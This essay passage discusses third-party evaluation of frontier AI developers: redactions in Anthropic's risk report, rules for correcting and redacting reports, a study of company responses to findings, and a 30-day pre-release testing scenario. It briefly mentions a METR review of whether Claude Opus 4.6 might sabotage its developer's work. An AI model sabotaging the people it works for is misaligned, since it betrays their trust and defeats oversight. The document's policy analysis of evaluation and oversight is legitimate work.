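Brinsa describes a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report that only someone with access to both could have noticed. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement wasn't false, but "about two" would have been more informative.

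METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic in May, when it found that an earlier risk report from the company didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because of weaknesses in a survey. In March, METR (2026) had reviewed a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR read the full text, and its review covered the redactions in the public version. An evaluator that has seen both versions can at least warn readers if the redactions are misleading.

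However, the arrangement depends on good relations. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an earlier exercise with several companies. METR sent them a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval, and made small corrections. But it had also removed some interesting supporting details without telling readers about each removal. Companies had a "silent exit option", so one could presumably have left without the public finding out. METR said openly that it did this because it needs to keep working with the companies.

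### Who should see what a developer removes

Members of the British Parliament have since tried to see the evidence that METR couldn't publish. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked Anthropic for the full report on 27 November. Anthropic's head of operations in Britain and Ireland, White (2026), refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

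Anthropic's concern that competitors would learn from the material is a much weaker reason to refuse Byrne's second request. An official with both security clearance and technical knowledge could check METR's reasoning without publishing anything, though a parliamentary committee might leak the data and its members may lack the expertise to judge it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted the redactions if there would otherwise be no report, and suggested that Congress use its legal powers to obtain the redacted material.

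*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that secret evidence creates a more basic problem, because other researchers can't debate it and the field can't develop standards. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. There are no settled methods for measuring the risk that people will lose control of AI, and companies rarely make claims that an auditor could simply verify. Showing the evidence to a confidential reader would help with one report, but it wouldn't let the wider field develop standards.

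A testing body's agreement with developers could treat the possible reasons for changing a report differently:

- Correcting errors: the developer gets a fixed period, perhaps a week, to point out mistakes. The body decides whether to accept each correction and publishes any disagreement that remains.
- Protecting secrets: the developer has to explain what harm each detail could do. Someone who works for neither side decides, and the report marks what is missing and how much the conclusion depends on it.
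- Vetoing findings: the developer has no right to remove a conclusion or delay it beyond the agreed date.

Protecting secrets needs the most care, because a company can weaken a conclusion by removing the evidence for it. METR's terms prevented Anthropic from doing this unnoticed, but they didn't give anyone the power to overrule Anthropic if it redacted too much.

In MLPerf, the MLCommons speed tests, competitors inspect one another's entries before publication. In the main category, all entrants must run the same AI models to the same standard of accuracy, so a rival's engineers can tell whether a result is suspiciously fast.

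Anthropic couldn't have shown its internal research data to OpenAI in the same way, because it wanted to avoid helping competitors. But rivals could review the parts of a safety evaluation that contain no company secrets, such as the scoring software and the statistical method. MLPerf also lets a company withdraw its entry before publication. Withholding a slow computer's results does little harm, but a safety tester shouldn't allow withdrawals, because developers would most want to withdraw the results the public most needs.

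### Whether companies act on the findings

A published result may still change nothing. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a Harvard study from November 2026, looked for public evidence that companies had responded to outside evaluations. The researchers collected 449 reports from government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations, published between March 2023 and August 2026, and narrowed down what they found:

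| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard | 211 |
| Of these, findings that met the study's test for significant risk | 179 |
| Of these, findings without a specific and proportionate public response from the company | 154 |

The last figure is 86 percent of the significant findings. A company counted as responding only if it documented a specific measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and publicly connected it to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

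Companies have probably fixed more problems than the study counted. A developer may repair a fault before the evaluator's report comes out, or change a safeguard without mentioning who prompted it. The classifications also depend on the researchers' judgment. The study therefore shows that the public usually can't tell whether companies acted on the serious findings, but it doesn't prove that companies ignored 86 percent of them.

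A testing body could make this much easier to check. It could ask the developer to answer every serious finding within, say, 30 days, and publish the answer or the fact that none arrived. If the developer reported a repair, the body would rerun the failed test and add some new variations, in case the repair worked only on the original examples. The Belfer researchers favour formal procedures for response, repair and follow-up like those in other industries. A body that only measures could do all of this, but it couldn't compel the developer to make a repair.

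### A model's 30 days before release

Hassabis would allow 30 days for testing, so even small delays would matter. In the table's example, a developer plans to release a model in 30 days, and a full set of hacking tests takes 20 days. The table compares a government body that runs a voluntary scheme, a private body that relies on contracts, and a private body under a public supervisor with legal powers.

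| Days before release | Government | Private | Supervised | What the developer could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30: supply the model | Developer volunteers it | Developer agrees by contract | Developer must supply it by law | Delay by sending it late or without working tools |
| 29–26: set up | Officials, with the developer's engineers | The body's staff, with the developer's engineers | The body's staff; the supervisor can order help | Steer by withholding the best tools |
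| 25–6: run the tests | Officials, using classified knowledge | The body's staff | The body's staff, with advice from security agencies | Steer by replacing the model halfway through |
| 5–1: review the draft | Officials decide on changes | The contract decides what the developer may redact | The supervisor rules on disputed secrets | Suppress evidence by calling it confidential |
| 0: release | Developer decides | Developer decides | The supervisor can postpone it | Press for release before testing is complete |
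| Afterwards: publish | Officials decide what to publish | The body publishes what the contract allows | The body publishes what the law requires | Suppress the report by lobbying or threatening to end cooperation |

Suppose the tools start working five days late, so testing starts on day 20. On day 12 the developer sends a new version of the model, which it says fixes an important fault. The testers have now spent eight days on a version that nobody will release, and have seven days left for the new one, enough for only about a third of the planned tests. The developer may be acting in good faith, but one that wanted to avoid a thorough test could do the same.

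The government office can ask for more time, but the developer can refuse. Officials may have other powers, such as the export controls they used against Anthropic in June, but those are a crude way to get two more weeks of testing. The private body can only report that it didn't finish, and only if its contract allows that. Under the supervised scheme, the law could start the testing period when the tools work and extend it if the developer makes a significant change. The supervisor would need staff who could judge which changes are significant.

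Suppose the tests go ahead and the new version completes seven of ten simulated break-ins. The developer objects that the testers gave it a password that a real attacker wouldn't have. This might be a good objection, and the body could rerun those tasks without the password. If the score fell to three, the body should publish both results. If the developer objected only to publishing the first score, a reviewer would have no technical question to settle.

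At the government office, a minister or the White House might still hold back the report, whether or not the developer asked. At the private body, the developer might redact the record of how the model broke in, so outsiders couldn't judge how realistic the attacks were. The developer might also hint that it would choose a different tester next time. The supervised body would have a duty to publish, but the developer could claim that most of the report was secret, then appeal when the supervisor disagreed. A long appeal could keep the evidence from the public until well after the model's release.

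All three bodies could reduce this risk by deciding the format of a short public notice before day 30, while nobody knows the result yet. On release day, the notice would identify the version tested, list the tests completed and give the main scores with their margins of error. It would also state how much material the developer had asked to remove and whether any appeal was still under way. The full report could follow, but customers would know on release day if the testers had finished only a third of their work.
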